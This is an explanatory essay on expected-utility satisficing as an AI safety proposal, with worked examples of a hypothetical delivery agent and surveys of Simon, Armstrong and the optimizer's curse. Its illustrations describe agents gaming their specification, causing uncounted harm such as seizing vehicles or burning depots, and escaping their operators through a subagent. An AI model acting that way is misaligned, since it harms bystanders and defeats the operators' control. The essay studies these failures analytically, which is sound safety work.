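# How expected-utility satisficing fails, and the repairs proposed for it

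## What is an expected-utility satisficer, and why would anyone build one?

In decision theory, an expected-utility satisficer is an agent that may follow any policy whose expected utility is at least a fixed threshold. AI safety researchers took up the idea because the standard model of a rational agent, which always takes the option with the highest expected utility, looks dangerous when the agent is powerful and its designers have stated its goal imperfectly. An agent that only has to reach a threshold seemed likely to do less damage.

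The definitions need only a little notation. *Utility*, written U, is a number for each way things might turn out, and it is high where the designers told the agent, rightly or wrongly, that things have gone well. A *policy*, written π, is a complete rule saying what the agent does in every situation, possibly by chance. *Expected utility*, written E[U | π], is the average of the utilities that might result from following π, each weighted by its probability:

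E[U | π] = P(o₁ | π) · U(o₁) + P(o₂ | π) · U(o₂) + …

Here o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes. A *maximizer* follows a policy with the highest expected utility available. A satisficer has a threshold t and will follow any policy π with E[U | π] ≥ t. These policies form the *acceptable set*. If t is above the best attainable expected utility, the set is empty. If t equals it, the set contains only the maximizer's policies, so a satisficer differs from a maximizer only when t is lower.

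Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) formally treat agents of this general kind in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. Their environment has finitely many states, and each action leads to a next state with known probabilities. A policy takes the current state and the agent's memory, and returns probabilities for what to do and what to remember. Quantities called "evaluation metrics" change at each step, and the user specifies a set that must contain their expected totals. When there is one metric and the set runs from t up to the highest attainable total, this condition is exactly the satisficer's rule.

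The condition applies to the expected total, calculated before the agent acts, and doesn't limit the total of any single run. Policies in this framework can also use chance and memory, so an agent can toss a coin at the start, remember the result, and follow one policy on heads and another on tails. This is a *mixture*, a policy that picks one of several other policies at random, with fixed probabilities. A mixture belongs to the acceptable set whenever its expected utility is high enough.

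An invented example makes this concrete. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a delivery agent's utility is the number of boxes it delivers in a day, and its threshold is t = 20. It has three basic policies:

- *Idle* delivers 0 boxes.
- *Plain* delivers 20 boxes for certain.
- *Extreme* delivers 1,000 boxes for certain and does grave harm along the way. Perhaps the agent seizes every vehicle in the city and drives them through crowds.

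The harm in Extreme is *uncounted harm*, meaning damage that people care about but the agent's utility function leaves out. U is a count of boxes, so Extreme scores 1,000 with or without the crowds. The acceptable set contains Plain and Extreme but not Idle.

### Why not maximize?

With these three policies, a maximizer follows Extreme because Extreme delivers 980 more boxes than Plain and the harm subtracts nothing from the maximizer's utility. It would still choose Extreme over Plain if Extreme delivered 21 boxes instead of 1,000. It would also choose an even more destructive policy over Extreme if that policy delivered 1,001.

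The general worry about maximizing an imperfect utility function is that the agent may sacrifice whatever the function omits. The more policies the agent can search through, the more likely it is to find one that gains a little more utility by sacrificing a great deal of something the designers forgot to mention. Dima and colleagues use the established term "specification gaming" for a policy that earns a high expected total in a way nobody intended, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, which announced work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Another example is a system built to reduce cancer, which might do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to get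 cancer.

Dima and colleagues give reasons to doubt that writing a better utility function will be enough. Many tasks are hard to express as a single function to be maximized, and human preferences are hard to learn and may be hard to combine across the people affected. If the function is likely to leave something out even after repeated corrections, it makes sense to also consider how hard the agent optimizes it.

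Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) explains the appeal of satisficing before attacking it. A maximizer tries to get as much utility as it can from the universe, whereas a satisficer needs only to reach a certain level of expected utility. His example is an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes, with a target of 9. Once the agent is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it can stop. It doesn't need to make more, or to keep recounting the ten to become surer that they exist. MIRI similarly suggested that agents that look for good strategies, but not maximally good ones, seem less likely to find extraordinary and unconventional ones. It acknowledged that such agents would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI along with some of the risks.

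In the delivery example, the satisficer's rule permits Plain, which the maximizer's rule did not. That is a real gain, but the rule doesn't require the agent to choose Plain. *Mild optimization*, an article on agents that do a task without pursuing tiny further improvements, makes this point with a robot that has to paint one car pink. If the robot may carry out any policy with at least a 0.95 chance of a pink car, it may paint one car and stop. But it may also carry out a policy with a 0.99999999 chance, however drastic the steps involved. The hope for satisficing therefore also depends on the assumption that an agent that is free to stop at "enough" will usually do so.

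Dima and colleagues build on a more modest version of the motive. Because the agent needn't maximize, many policies meet the user's requirement, which leaves the designers room to apply separate safety criteria when the agent picks its actions. This seems to be the more defensible reason for building a satisficer, but accepting it means conceding that the threshold alone won't keep anyone safe.

### Simon's satisficing

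Herbert Simon made the word "satisficing" from "satisfy" and "suffice" (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, 2015). He was concerned that people cannot do the calculations that economic theory expected of them. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which he published in 1955, proposed that a person sets an "aspiration level" that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, then searches until an option turns up that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, without waiting to see whether a better one comes. The aspiration level can rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Searching this way can save a lot of effort. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions where a sequence of sixteen moves allowed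 roughly 10²⁴ legal variations, and he needed to examine fewer than 100.

Like Simon's agent, an expected-utility satisficer settles for an option that is good enough, which here means one whose expected utility meets a threshold. Simon's agent settles because searching and calculating take time and effort, but an expected-utility satisficer may already know the expected utility of every policy and have no search to cut short. In *Rationality within Reason*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (1992) remarks that when the options are already laid out and ranked, it is hard to see the point of taking one that isn't the best. He sees satisficing as useful for ending a search, as when a diner walks along a cafeteria line and takes the first adequate meal. In AI safety, there is a different reason to satisfice. If the ranking is untrustworthy, its top entry may be the worst option, so there is a point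 in settling for less even when searching takes no effort.

Schmidtz also distinguishes satisficing from moderation. Whether someone is moderate depends on how much they want, and a satisficer can want a great deal. His example is a person whose idea of a satisfactory life is to be a millionaire by thirty. Likewise, if the delivery agent's designers set t at 900 boxes and its only options were Idle, Plain and Extreme, it would have to follow Extreme.

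The other large change is that an expected-utility satisficer averages over possible outcomes. Simon's main rule tells the agent to find an option *all* of whose possible outcomes are satisfactory. Michael Byron points out in *Satisficing and Maximizing* that this rule needs no probabilities and guarantees a satisfactory outcome. An expected-utility test needs probabilities and offers no such guarantee, because very good outcomes can offset bad ones in the average.

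Simon (1953), a RAND Corporation draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, lists several decision rules. One requires every outcome to have a payoff of at least k, another requires only that the *expected* payoff be at least k, and a third considers the total probability of outcomes that fall short of k. The second is the expected-utility satisficer's rule, which Simon wrote down about sixty years before AI safety researchers began seriously debating it. The 1955 article kept the requirement that every outcome be satisfactory and dropped the expected-payoff rule.

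Later work on machine learning applied Simon's stopping rule to average rewards. In the standard algorithm that *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes, an agent tries actions at random until the mean reward of at least one of them exceeds the aspiration level. It then stops exploring and takes the action with the highest mean so far.

### Three rules with one name

This history has left "satisficer" as a name for at least three different rules, and people who argue about satisficers sometimes have different ones in mind:

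- (a) Follow any policy whose expected utility is at least t.
- (b) Follow any policy under which utility reaches t with high enough probability, say 95%.
- (c) Maximize the expected value of utility capped at t, so that everything above t counts as exactly t.

The three rules usually give the same result for a policy with a single certain outcome. For example, Plain passes all three and Idle fails all three. The differences appear when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the delivery agent considers a mixture that follows Extreme with probability 2% and Idle with probability 98%.

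| Policy | Expected boxes, for rule (a) | Chance of at least 20 boxes, for rule (b) | Expected boxes with a cap of 20, for rule (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Plain | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Extreme | 1,000 | 100% | 20 |
| 2% Extreme, 98% Idle | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |

The mixture's expected utility is 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 0 = 20, which meets the threshold, so rule (a) permits it just as it permits Plain. This is strange, because an agent that followed the mixture every day would deliver nothing on about 49 days out of 50 and do grave harm on the remaining one. Rule (b) excludes the mixture because it reaches 20 boxes only 2% of the time. Under rule (c), the 1,000 boxes count as 20, so the mixture's expected capped utility is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, far below Plain's.

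Extreme on its own, however, passes (a) and (b) and ties with Plain for first place under (c), because all three rules depend only on the number of boxes.

Reverdy and colleagues distinguish (a) from (b) in their study of bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Satisficing in *mean* reward means finding an option whose average reward is above the threshold, however widely its rewards vary. Satisficing in the reward the agent *actually receives*, which they call robust satisficing, takes that variation into account. They also prove that when rewards follow a bell curve, problems of one kind can be translated into problems of the other. For example, if daily deliveries followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 boxes, a 95% chance of at least 20 boxes would be equivalent to an average of at least about 23.3. In such cases a somewhat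 higher threshold on the average has the same effect, which may be why the distinction is easy to overlook. The translation fails for the mixture of Extreme and Idle, which is nothing like a bell curve.

One commenter on Armstrong's post confused rules (a) and (c) by assuming that a satisficer would definitely prefer 20 paperclips for certain to a 90% chance of an astronomically large number. With a target of 9, that is true of an agent that caps its utility at 9, which values the gamble at 8.1 and the sure thing at 9. An agent with a threshold on expected utility has no such preference, because both options have an expected utility above 9. Another commenter explained that the difference is whether the cap of 9 is applied after taking the average or before. An agent that applies it after is satisfied with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, whose average is 10, while an agent that applies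 it before would rather just make nine paperclips.

Armstrong set rule (c) aside as "simply a maximiser with a bounded utility function", and he was right to class it with the maximizers. If the pink-car robot's utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, a second pink car adds nothing, but the robot still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance. It will use up more of the world's resources if doing so raises that chance to 0.99999, whereas rule (a) would at least allow it to stop.

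## What does the threshold leave undecided?

An expected-utility satisficer's rule sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones but doesn't rank the acceptable ones. A maximizer's rule can also leave a choice open when two policies tie for first, but then both have the same expected utility. The delivery agent may choose either Plain or Extreme, even though they differ by 980 boxes and a great deal of uncounted harm. Someone who knows the agent's utility function, threshold and options still can't predict what it will do without knowing how it picks among the acceptable policies.

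Armstrong argued in 2015 that this is the real problem with satisficers, rather than the one he had described in 2011. He imagined an agent with an expected-utility threshold of 0.5, whose utility grows with the square of the number of paperclips it makes, at least until the numbers become astronomical. Within the next minute it can press a button that makes one paperclip, which is enough to meet the threshold. But it could also escape from its operators, send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. Or it could write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, make people on Reddit invent creative ways of pressing the button, and use the best one. All three plans produce the paperclip, so all are acceptable. The definition of a satisficer doesn't limit it to the minimum required to reach its goal, though people tend to picture it that way. Armstrong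 concluded that designers who want that behaviour have to build it in deliberately.

The agent has no reason to make cream cheese, since it gains no utility by doing so, but it also has no reason to refrain. Any agent that acts must have some procedure for choosing a single policy from the acceptable set, and a satisficer with a harmless procedure would be harmless. Armstrong's argument shows that the threshold wouldn't be what made it harmless, but it doesn't show that a typical satisficer would do anything bizarre.

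### Why the maximizing policy always passes

One policy in the acceptable set deserves special attention because it is the one the designers were trying to avoid. In *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong writes the satisficer's test as a step function g, where g(x) = 0 if x is below t and g(x) = 1 if x is at least t. A satisficer is then an agent that maximizes g(E[U | π]). As x rises, g(x) may stay level or jump up, but it never falls. So for any two policies p and q:

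if E[U | p] > E[U | q], then g(E[U | p]) ≥ g(E[U | q])

The first half is a maximizer's reason for choosing p over q, and the second half means that a satisficer may make the same choice. So if any policy reaches the threshold, a policy with the highest expected utility reaches it too. But a policy that reaches the threshold need not have the highest expected utility, because g(20) and g(1,000) are both 1.

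Adjusting the threshold therefore can't remove the maximizing policy without removing every other policy too. If the designers raise t to 500, the delivery agent can no longer choose Plain but can still choose Extreme. If they lower t to 0, Idle becomes acceptable and Extreme remains so. The same problem affects any test in which a higher expected utility never turns a pass into a fail. To exclude Extreme, the designers need a test that rejects some policies because their expected utility is too high, or one that depends on something other than expected utility.

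Here g applies to the average, as in rule (a). An agent that maximized E[g(U)] instead would maximize the probability that utility reaches t, which is the quantity in rule (b).

### Making things worse on purpose

Moral philosophers have had a parallel argument about *satisficing consequentialism*. Consequentialism judges acts by how good their outcomes are, and its standard form requires the best outcome available. Many people find this too demanding, because the time and money they spend on an evening at the cinema could nearly always do more good elsewhere. In 1984 Michael Slote proposed that an outcome need only be good enough, and suggested that "enough" might be some percentage of the most good the agent could do.

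Bradley, in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), formulates several versions of the view and objects that all of them permit people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. A case from Tim Mulgan, retold in Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023), shows how serious this problem can be. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. Someone could stop it and save all ten by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track. Or they could shoot a bystander, Bob, so that his body falls on the track and stops the trolley. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, so it achieves roughly 90% of the possible good. If 90% is good enough, the shooting is permissible.

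The delivery agent can do something similar. Suppose its van already holds 30 boxes, all of which it could easily deliver. It could throw ten into the river, deliver the other 20, and still meet the threshold. Unlike the crowds in Extreme, the lost boxes already count in the utility function, so a better utility function would not solve this problem.

*Willpower Satisficing* (Richard Yetter Chappell, 2019) describes Slote's original defence as holding that it can be rational to pick a worse option gratuitously. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing* (2015), finds this very hard to believe, and gives the example of selling a house. It seems reasonable to accept an offer of $150,000 as good enough, even if the seller expects that holding out would bring in more. But if one buyer writes down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, it would be irrational to take the lower. The threshold can't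 explain the difference, because $150,000 meets it both times. The difference is that holding out for a better offer means prolonged anxiety, while picking the higher of two written offers doesn't.

Slote's permission to take less than the best makes more sense for a machine whose designers distrust its utility function, but those designers need more than a permission. As Tenenbaum points out, most satisficing rules only permit an agent to settle for less. Nobody claims that people *ought* to pass up an option they know to be better merely because a worse one is good enough. The delivery agent's designers want a rule close to that, at least when the option the agent's utility function ranks higher is Extreme.

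In Tenenbaum's summary, Philip Pettit's 1984 version of satisficing tells the agent to take roughly the first option above the threshold. A machine can follow this instruction if its designers settle the order in which it considers its options.

Chappell takes a different approach to Bradley's objection. He allows people to settle for less only when doing so spares them a burden. On his view, an act is permissible if and only if it produces at least as much utility as every alternative that is either

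- acceptably burdensome, or
- no more burdensome than the act itself.

The burden he has in mind is willpower, the mental effort of getting oneself to do something. Morality can demand at most the effort a person would have to be willing to make to show adequate concern for others. Someone who throws away a benefit for no reason breaks the rule, because a better act was available at no greater effort. Finding restraint difficult doesn't excuse malicious people. Adequate concern would require them to overcome their malice, so the limit for them includes whatever effort that takes.

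Slater replies that small differences in effort still produce terrible verdicts. In one case, a rescuer who enters a collapsing building can save either one child or two, and will lose both arms either way. Most people would say that the rescuer may stay outside, but that anyone who goes in must save both children. Chappell's rule gives the same verdict if saving two takes no more effort than saving one. Slater then makes saving the second child very slightly harder, because the rescuer knows that this child has a cold and will pass it on. Now the rule permits saving only one. Slater also builds murder cases on the same pattern, and tries several amendments that compare acts requiring similar effort. One promising amendment weighs the extra good against the extra effort, but it permits a person to shoot Bob if they hate him so much that sparing him would take enormous willpower.

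Very little of Chappell's justification applies to a machine, because a machine has no weakness of will to allow for. His formula could still apply, with computing time or energy as the burden, but it requires the highest utility at each level of effort, so it forbids Plain if Plain and Extreme take equal effort. If both take more effort than the ceiling, the delivery agent may sit idle or follow Extreme, but it may not deliver 20 boxes in the ordinary way. Slater had already objected to this strictness in ethics, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*. Under the formula, for example, it would be wrong to take your mother to your favourite restaurant if going to hers took no more effort and produced slightly more happiness overall. In ethics the strictness leads to a few harsh verdicts, but in an agent with an untrustworthy utility function it brings back most of the danger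 of maximizing.

The part of Chappell's view worth keeping is that an agent should have a reason for accepting a worse-scoring option. A machine's designers have such a reason, which is harm that the score doesn't count, so they should probably treat disruption to the world as the burden, rather than the machine's own effort. Slater's Bob-hater example also supports this choice, because the effort an act takes depends on who is acting. A delivery agent that already has software for taking control of vehicles, for instance, might find Extreme easier than driving its own van.

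### Four ways to choose

Some designs explicitly leave a choice open. When there is only one quantity to control, the agent that Dima and colleagues describe picks an action "freely" and then mixes in enough of a counteracting action to bring the expected total where it should be. The agent still needs a rule for making the free choice, and each of the four obvious candidates requires something that the threshold doesn't provide.

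| Which acceptable policy? | What the designers must supply | Result if the options are Idle, Plain and Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| The first one found | An order of search | Plain or Extreme, whichever comes up first |
| A random one | A probability for each policy | Extreme half the time, if the probabilities are equal |
| The one with the lowest expected utility | Accurate expected utilities | Plain |
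| The least costly one | A measure of cost | Plain, if the measure rates it cheaper than Extreme |

Taking the *first* acceptable policy is closest to Simon's idea, but it makes the result depend on the order of search. *A Satisficing Choice Model*, a study of consumers, treats this dependence as a basic difference between satisficing and the alternatives, and its experiment recorded how people searched as well as what they chose. For a machine, the rule relies on ordinary policies coming up before dangerous ones. That may be true of a planner that tries simple plans first, but not of one that generates its most promising candidates first, because the first acceptable policy may be the maximizing one. *Mild optimization* warns that a reasoning system contains many steps at which taking the highest-ranking candidate is as easy as taking a random good one. The standard algorithm in *Guaranteed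 satisficing and finite regret* ends with a maximizing step of this kind.

A *random* choice doesn't favour the top of the ranking, but it relies on dangerous policies making up a small share of the acceptable set. If one acceptable policy in 1,000 were as bad as Extreme, an agent that drew a new policy each day would do grave harm about once every 1,000 days. The share could be one in 1,000 or one in two, depending on how the designers count the policies.

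Choosing the *lowest* acceptable expected utility, which sounds like the "minimum required" that people imagine, assumes that uncounted harm increases with utility. That is true of Plain and Extreme but needn't be true in general. A policy that delivers exactly 20 boxes by driving through crowds ties with Plain. The rule also strengthens Bradley's objection, because the agent with 30 boxes in its van now *has* to throw ten away. It can also require a gamble over sensible behaviour. If Plain delivered 21 boxes, the agent would have to choose the mixture of 2% Extreme and 98% Idle instead, because the mixture's expected utility is exactly 20. The agent is still optimizing, since it has to search for the policy that clears the threshold by the smallest margin.

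The *least costly* acceptable policy seems the most promising of the four. Writing C(π) for the cost of a policy, the agent minimizes C(π) among policies with E[U | π] ≥ t. This differs from maximizing utility minus cost. Suppose Plain costs the equivalent of 5 boxes and Extreme the equivalent of 500. Utility minus cost is then 15 for Plain and 500 for Extreme, so a maximizer would choose Extreme. The least-cost rule chooses Plain, because the extra 980 boxes make no difference once the threshold is met.

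The result then depends on what C measures. If it measures the agent's effort, a destructive shortcut may have the lowest C, and *Mild optimization* notes that building a second AI that optimizes hard might take the first one very little effort. If C measures side effects, the designers need a way to measure them, and any harm left out of both U and C does not affect the agent's choice. An agent that minimizes its measured side effects is also likely to find any flaw in the measure. *Mild optimization* therefore favors an agent that gets its impact fairly low and then stops trying to lower it, which in the notation used here means a second threshold, C(π) ≤ k. The two thresholds together leave a smaller acceptable set than the first alone, but the agent still needs a way to choose from it.

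### The missing search

A defender of satisficing could reply that nobody meant the threshold to work alone. Historically, this is mostly right, since Simon's aspiration level was part of a search, and recent models keep the connection. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), an agent sticks with a satisfactory action if it has one, and otherwise optimistically tries the actions it knows least about. The threshold in these models controls when the agent stops searching, and the search determines which option it ends up with. Once the designers specify the search, the agent's behaviour is defined.

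Adding a search doesn't always single out one option. In the bandit problems that Reverdy and colleagues study, an agent that requires complete certainty about which options clear the threshold never stops exploring. An agent that accepts a lower level of confidence stops after a finite time, but it settles on a set of acceptable options. The study's measure of loss doesn't distinguish between an option just above the threshold and one far above it, once the agent is confident enough that both clear it.

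The usual case for satisficing may also not apply to an agent that already knows its probabilities. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) find that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing under "risk" but can do very well under "uncertainty". An expected-utility satisficer needs probabilities for its outcomes, so it seems to belong with risk, the less favourable case. For the delivery agent, doing worse would mean fewer boxes, which shouldn't trouble its designers much. They are uncertain about what the box count leaves out, and the agent's probabilities don't cover that.

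A more serious weakness of the appeal to effort is that its protection depends on search taking a lot of effort. Tenenbaum explains how a maximizer can redescribe the house seller as a "local satisficer" and a "global maximizer", who accepts a good enough price because doing so is best overall once time and anxiety count too. A machine that stopped for this reason would stop later as searching became easier. If examining one more policy took effort equivalent to one box for the delivery agent, and it had already found Plain, it would still be worth examining several hundred more to find Extreme.

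## How do wild gambles pass a test on the average?

The mixture of 2% Extreme and 98% Idle meets the delivery agent's threshold because the 2% chance of 1,000 boxes raises the average to 20. Idle does no damage, but averaging also lets through mixtures that contain policies far worse than doing nothing, sometimes in large shares.

### Mixing in a bad policy

Expected utility is linear in a policy's probabilities. If an agent follows policy A with probability 1 − p and policy B with probability p, its expected utility is (1 − p) · E[U | A] + p · E[U | B], so each extra percentage point of B changes the total by the same amount. Ortega, Braun and colleagues point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) that a maximizer therefore never needs to randomize. A mixture's expected utility lies between those of the policies it combines, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

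For a satisficer, linearity has a less comfortable consequence. Let u_max be the utility of a strong policy, u the utility of a bad one that falls below the threshold, and p the bad one's share of the mixture. The mixture passes if

(1 − p) · u_max + p · u ≥ t

which rearranges to

p ≤ (u_max − t) / (u_max − u)

To see how permissive this is, suppose the box count subtracts boxes that the agent destroys, and add a policy called *Wreck*, which burns down a depot holding 100 boxes. Wreck's utility is −100, so it fails the test on its own. But if the agent mixes it with Extreme, it can choose Wreck with probability up to (1,000 − 20) / (1,000 + 100), or about 89%. At exactly 89%, the expected utility is 0.11 × 1,000 − 0.89 × 100 = 21. An agent that picked between the two at random each day with these odds would, on average, burn down a depot on 89 days out of 100 and seize the city's vehicles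 on the other 11, and it would still satisfy its designers' rule.

The numerator, u_max − t, is the agent's slack, the amount of expected utility it can give up and still pass. The denominator is the amount it loses by following the bad policy instead of the strong one. A worse policy can therefore make up less of the mixture. In a mixture with Extreme, a policy worth −10,000 can make up at most 8.9%, and one worth −1,000,000 at most about 0.1%. But the permitted share never reaches zero, and only damage that the utility function counts reduces it. A policy that delivers nothing and does enormous *uncounted* harm has a utility of 0, so it can make up 98% of the mixture, just as Idle can.

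The strong policy can be harmless. Suppose the agent finds a perfectly safe way to deliver 120 boxes. It could then mix that policy with Wreck and give Wreck a share of 100/220, or about 45%. If the agent could safely deliver a million boxes, the share would rise to 99.99%. A fixed threshold therefore restricts the agent less as it becomes more capable, which is the opposite of what its designers would want.

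Raising the threshold to 900 would limit Wreck's share of a mixture with Extreme to about 9%, but every acceptable mixture of Idle, Plain, Extreme and Wreck would then be mostly Extreme.

Each mixture of Wreck, Plain and Extreme corresponds to a point in a triangle with the three pure policies at its corners. Because expected utility is linear, a straight line separates the acceptable mixtures from the rest. With t = 20, the line runs from Plain's corner to a point 89% of the way from Extreme to Wreck, so 89% of the triangle's area is acceptable. If the agent drew a point at random from that area, its mixture would on average follow Wreck 30% of the time, Extreme 37% and Plain 33%. An upper limit on expected utility would not by itself exclude such mixtures, as *Agents that don’t become maximisers* concedes about its own design.

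### Gambles that need no dice

Forbidding the agent to randomize would not rule out wild gambles, because a policy with no randomness of its own can still have a very uncertain result. The agent could buy lottery tickets, depend on an unreliable road or sell to customers who may not pay.

In Ortega and colleagues' formula for expected utility, an agent takes action x with probability P(x), and the environment responds with observation y with probability Q(y | x). Each pair of x and y contributes P(x) · Q(y | x) · U(x, y) to the total. The two probabilities appear only as a product, so a 2% chance of a given utility contributes the same amount whether the randomness comes from the agent or from the environment.

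Consider a gamble that pays M boxes with probability t/M and otherwise pays nothing, where M is at least t. Its expected utility is always exactly t:

E[U] = (t/M) · M + (1 − t/M) · 0 = t

Its *variance*, the average squared distance of the utility from its expected value, is the average of U² minus the square of the average of U:

Var(U) = (t/M) · M² − t² = tM − t²

The mean doesn't depend on M at all, but the variance grows with M without limit. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is easier to interpret because it is in boxes. For t = 20:

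| Prize M | Chance of winning | Expected boxes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 140 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 20 | about 4,470 |

Plain has the same distribution of boxes as the first row. An agent that took the gamble in the last row every day would wait an average of about 137 years for its first successful delivery. The satisficer's rule treats Plain and this gamble alike.

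The gamble can also include a loss. If it pays M boxes with some probability and otherwise destroys L boxes, its expected utility is t when the chance of winning is (t + L) / (M + L), and its variance is then (t + L)(M − t). With M = 1,000 and L = 100, the chance of winning is 10.9% and the standard deviation is about 343 boxes. This is the same mixture of Extreme and Wreck, except that which of the two happens now depends on the world.

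Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give three bets that each have an expected utility of 4.5:

- A fair coin pays 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails.
- A fair coin pays 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails.
- A lottery with a million balls pays 5,499,999 for the single winning ball and loses 1 for any other.

The three gambles have standard deviations of about 5.5, one million and 5,500. A satisficer with a threshold of 4 may take any of them, although the second has an even chance of an enormous loss and the third almost guarantees a small one. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that nearly everyone would see these as very different bets.

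A defender of expected utility could reply that if U expressed exactly how good each outcome is, with any dislike of risk already built into the numbers, then a 2% chance of 1,000 would be as good as a certain 20. I think this is correct, but satisficing was attractive because the designers didn't have such a U. They used a box count because it was easy to write down. They don't believe that the thousandth box in a day is worth as much as the first, or that one day with 1,000 boxes makes up for 49 days without deliveries.

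Another defence of averages is that, over enough repetitions, an agent's average result will probably be close to its expected utility, so the good days should balance out the bad ones. This is fairly reasonable for the 2% gamble, since an agent that takes it daily has a better than 99.9% chance of winning at least once in a year. For the gamble with a prize of 1,000,000, that chance is about 0.7%. If the agent rolls its dice only once and then follows the chosen policy for good, there is no series of results to average.

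### Unbounded utilities, and why a maximizer gambles differently

When utility has an upper limit, a gamble fails the test if its chance of paying off is too small. If no policy could deliver more than 1,000 boxes in a day, and the worst result were 0, an acceptable policy would need at least a 2% chance of delivering something. A policy with an expected utility of exactly 20 could have a variance of at most 20 × 980 = 19,600, and no policy could have a variance above 500 × 500 = 250,000.

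If utility is unbounded, neither restriction holds. For any bad result and any chance of success above zero, some prize is large enough to bring the average up to t. For example, if an agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of success and destroys 100 boxes whenever it fails, a prize of about 120 billion boxes makes the gamble acceptable. An agent could therefore justify almost any behaviour if it believed the behaviour had a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous payoff. A limit on the number of boxes in the world would rule out the most absurd cases, but the limit has to be fairly close to t to rule out much recklessness.

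Maximizers are also indifferent to variance. Ortega and colleagues write that perfectly rational agents ignore everything about the spread of utility once the means are equal. But this indifference affects a maximizer's choice only when policies tie for the highest expected utility. Setting t equal to u_max in the formula for the bad policy's share makes the permitted share zero. A maximizing delivery agent never mixes Wreck into Extreme, because each percentage point of Wreck would lower the average delivery by 11 boxes.

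Maximizers also take wild gambles when these raise the average, even slightly. Suppose the delivery agent must choose between Plain and a 2.1% chance of 1,000 boxes. The gamble's expected utility is 21, so a maximizer has to take it, while a satisficer may stay with Plain. But a satisficer may also take gambles that gain nothing, or that lower its expected utility by as much as its slack allows. With Extreme available, that needless loss can be as large as 980 boxes.

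### Estimates that clear the threshold by luck

So far, the agent has known every expected utility exactly. In practice it would have to estimate them, and long shots are particularly hard to estimate. When the prize is 1,000,000 boxes, overstating the chance of winning by 0.001 percentage points adds 10 boxes to the estimate, which is half the threshold.

Errors matter even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that overestimates and underestimates cancel out across all the policies the agent considers. Overestimating a mediocre policy can lift it over the threshold, and underestimating a good one can push it below, so the agent overestimates the passing policies on average.

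Suppose the true expected utilities of the policies under consideration are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and each estimate contains an independent error with the same distribution. If the agent's threshold is 20 and it estimates a policy's expected utility at 24, the policy passes, but the agent should expect its true value to be only 12.

Policies that are truly worth 24 are rare, while policies worth around 12 are common. An estimate of 24 is therefore more likely to come from an ordinary policy with a lucky error than from an excellent one with no error. Write m for the average true value, σ for the standard deviation of true values, s for the standard deviation of the errors, and x for the estimate. Bayes' rule then gives

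expected true value = m + [σ² / (σ² + s²)] · (x − m)

Here the fraction is 100 / (100 + 100) = ½, so the expected true value is 12. The policy seemed to exceed the threshold by 4 boxes, but it is expected to fall short by 8. The chance that it is truly worth 20 or more is about 13%.

The policies whose estimates reach 20 have an average estimate of about 26.4 but an average true value of about 13.2. Fewer than one in five of them has a true value of at least 20.

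Decision analysts know a version of this problem that affects maximizers, called the "optimizer's curse". The name seems to come from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. *Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which three options are each truly worth 0 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate is biased, but the highest of the three will be 0.85 on average, so someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that with 30 options, the expected disappointment is around twice the standard deviation of the errors.

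The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others, because luck then has less influence on the choice. But it is still larger than Smith and Winkler first thought. In *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007), they reported an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper. At that separation, people would still pick the truly best option 73% of the time, but they can be disappointed even when they do.

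Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, extended the idea to thresholds. He defines the satisficer's curse as the systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold, and he calls it the most general of these curses. It can occur even without competing options, since an agent that examines a single policy and accepts it only if the estimate is high enough will, on average, overestimate the policies it accepts.

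A satisficer can overestimate its chosen policy by less than a maximizer does. Suppose the agent in the bell-curve example examines policies in random order and takes the first whose estimate reaches 20. It will overestimate that policy by about 13 boxes on average, however many policies remain unexamined. A maximizer that picks the highest of 30 estimates will overestimate by about 14 boxes, and one that picks the highest of 1,000 by about 23. Searching for the highest estimate also means searching for the most extreme errors, which is one good argument for stopping early. But the satisficer's error grows with its threshold. If it required an estimate of at least 40, it would overestimate by about 22 boxes.

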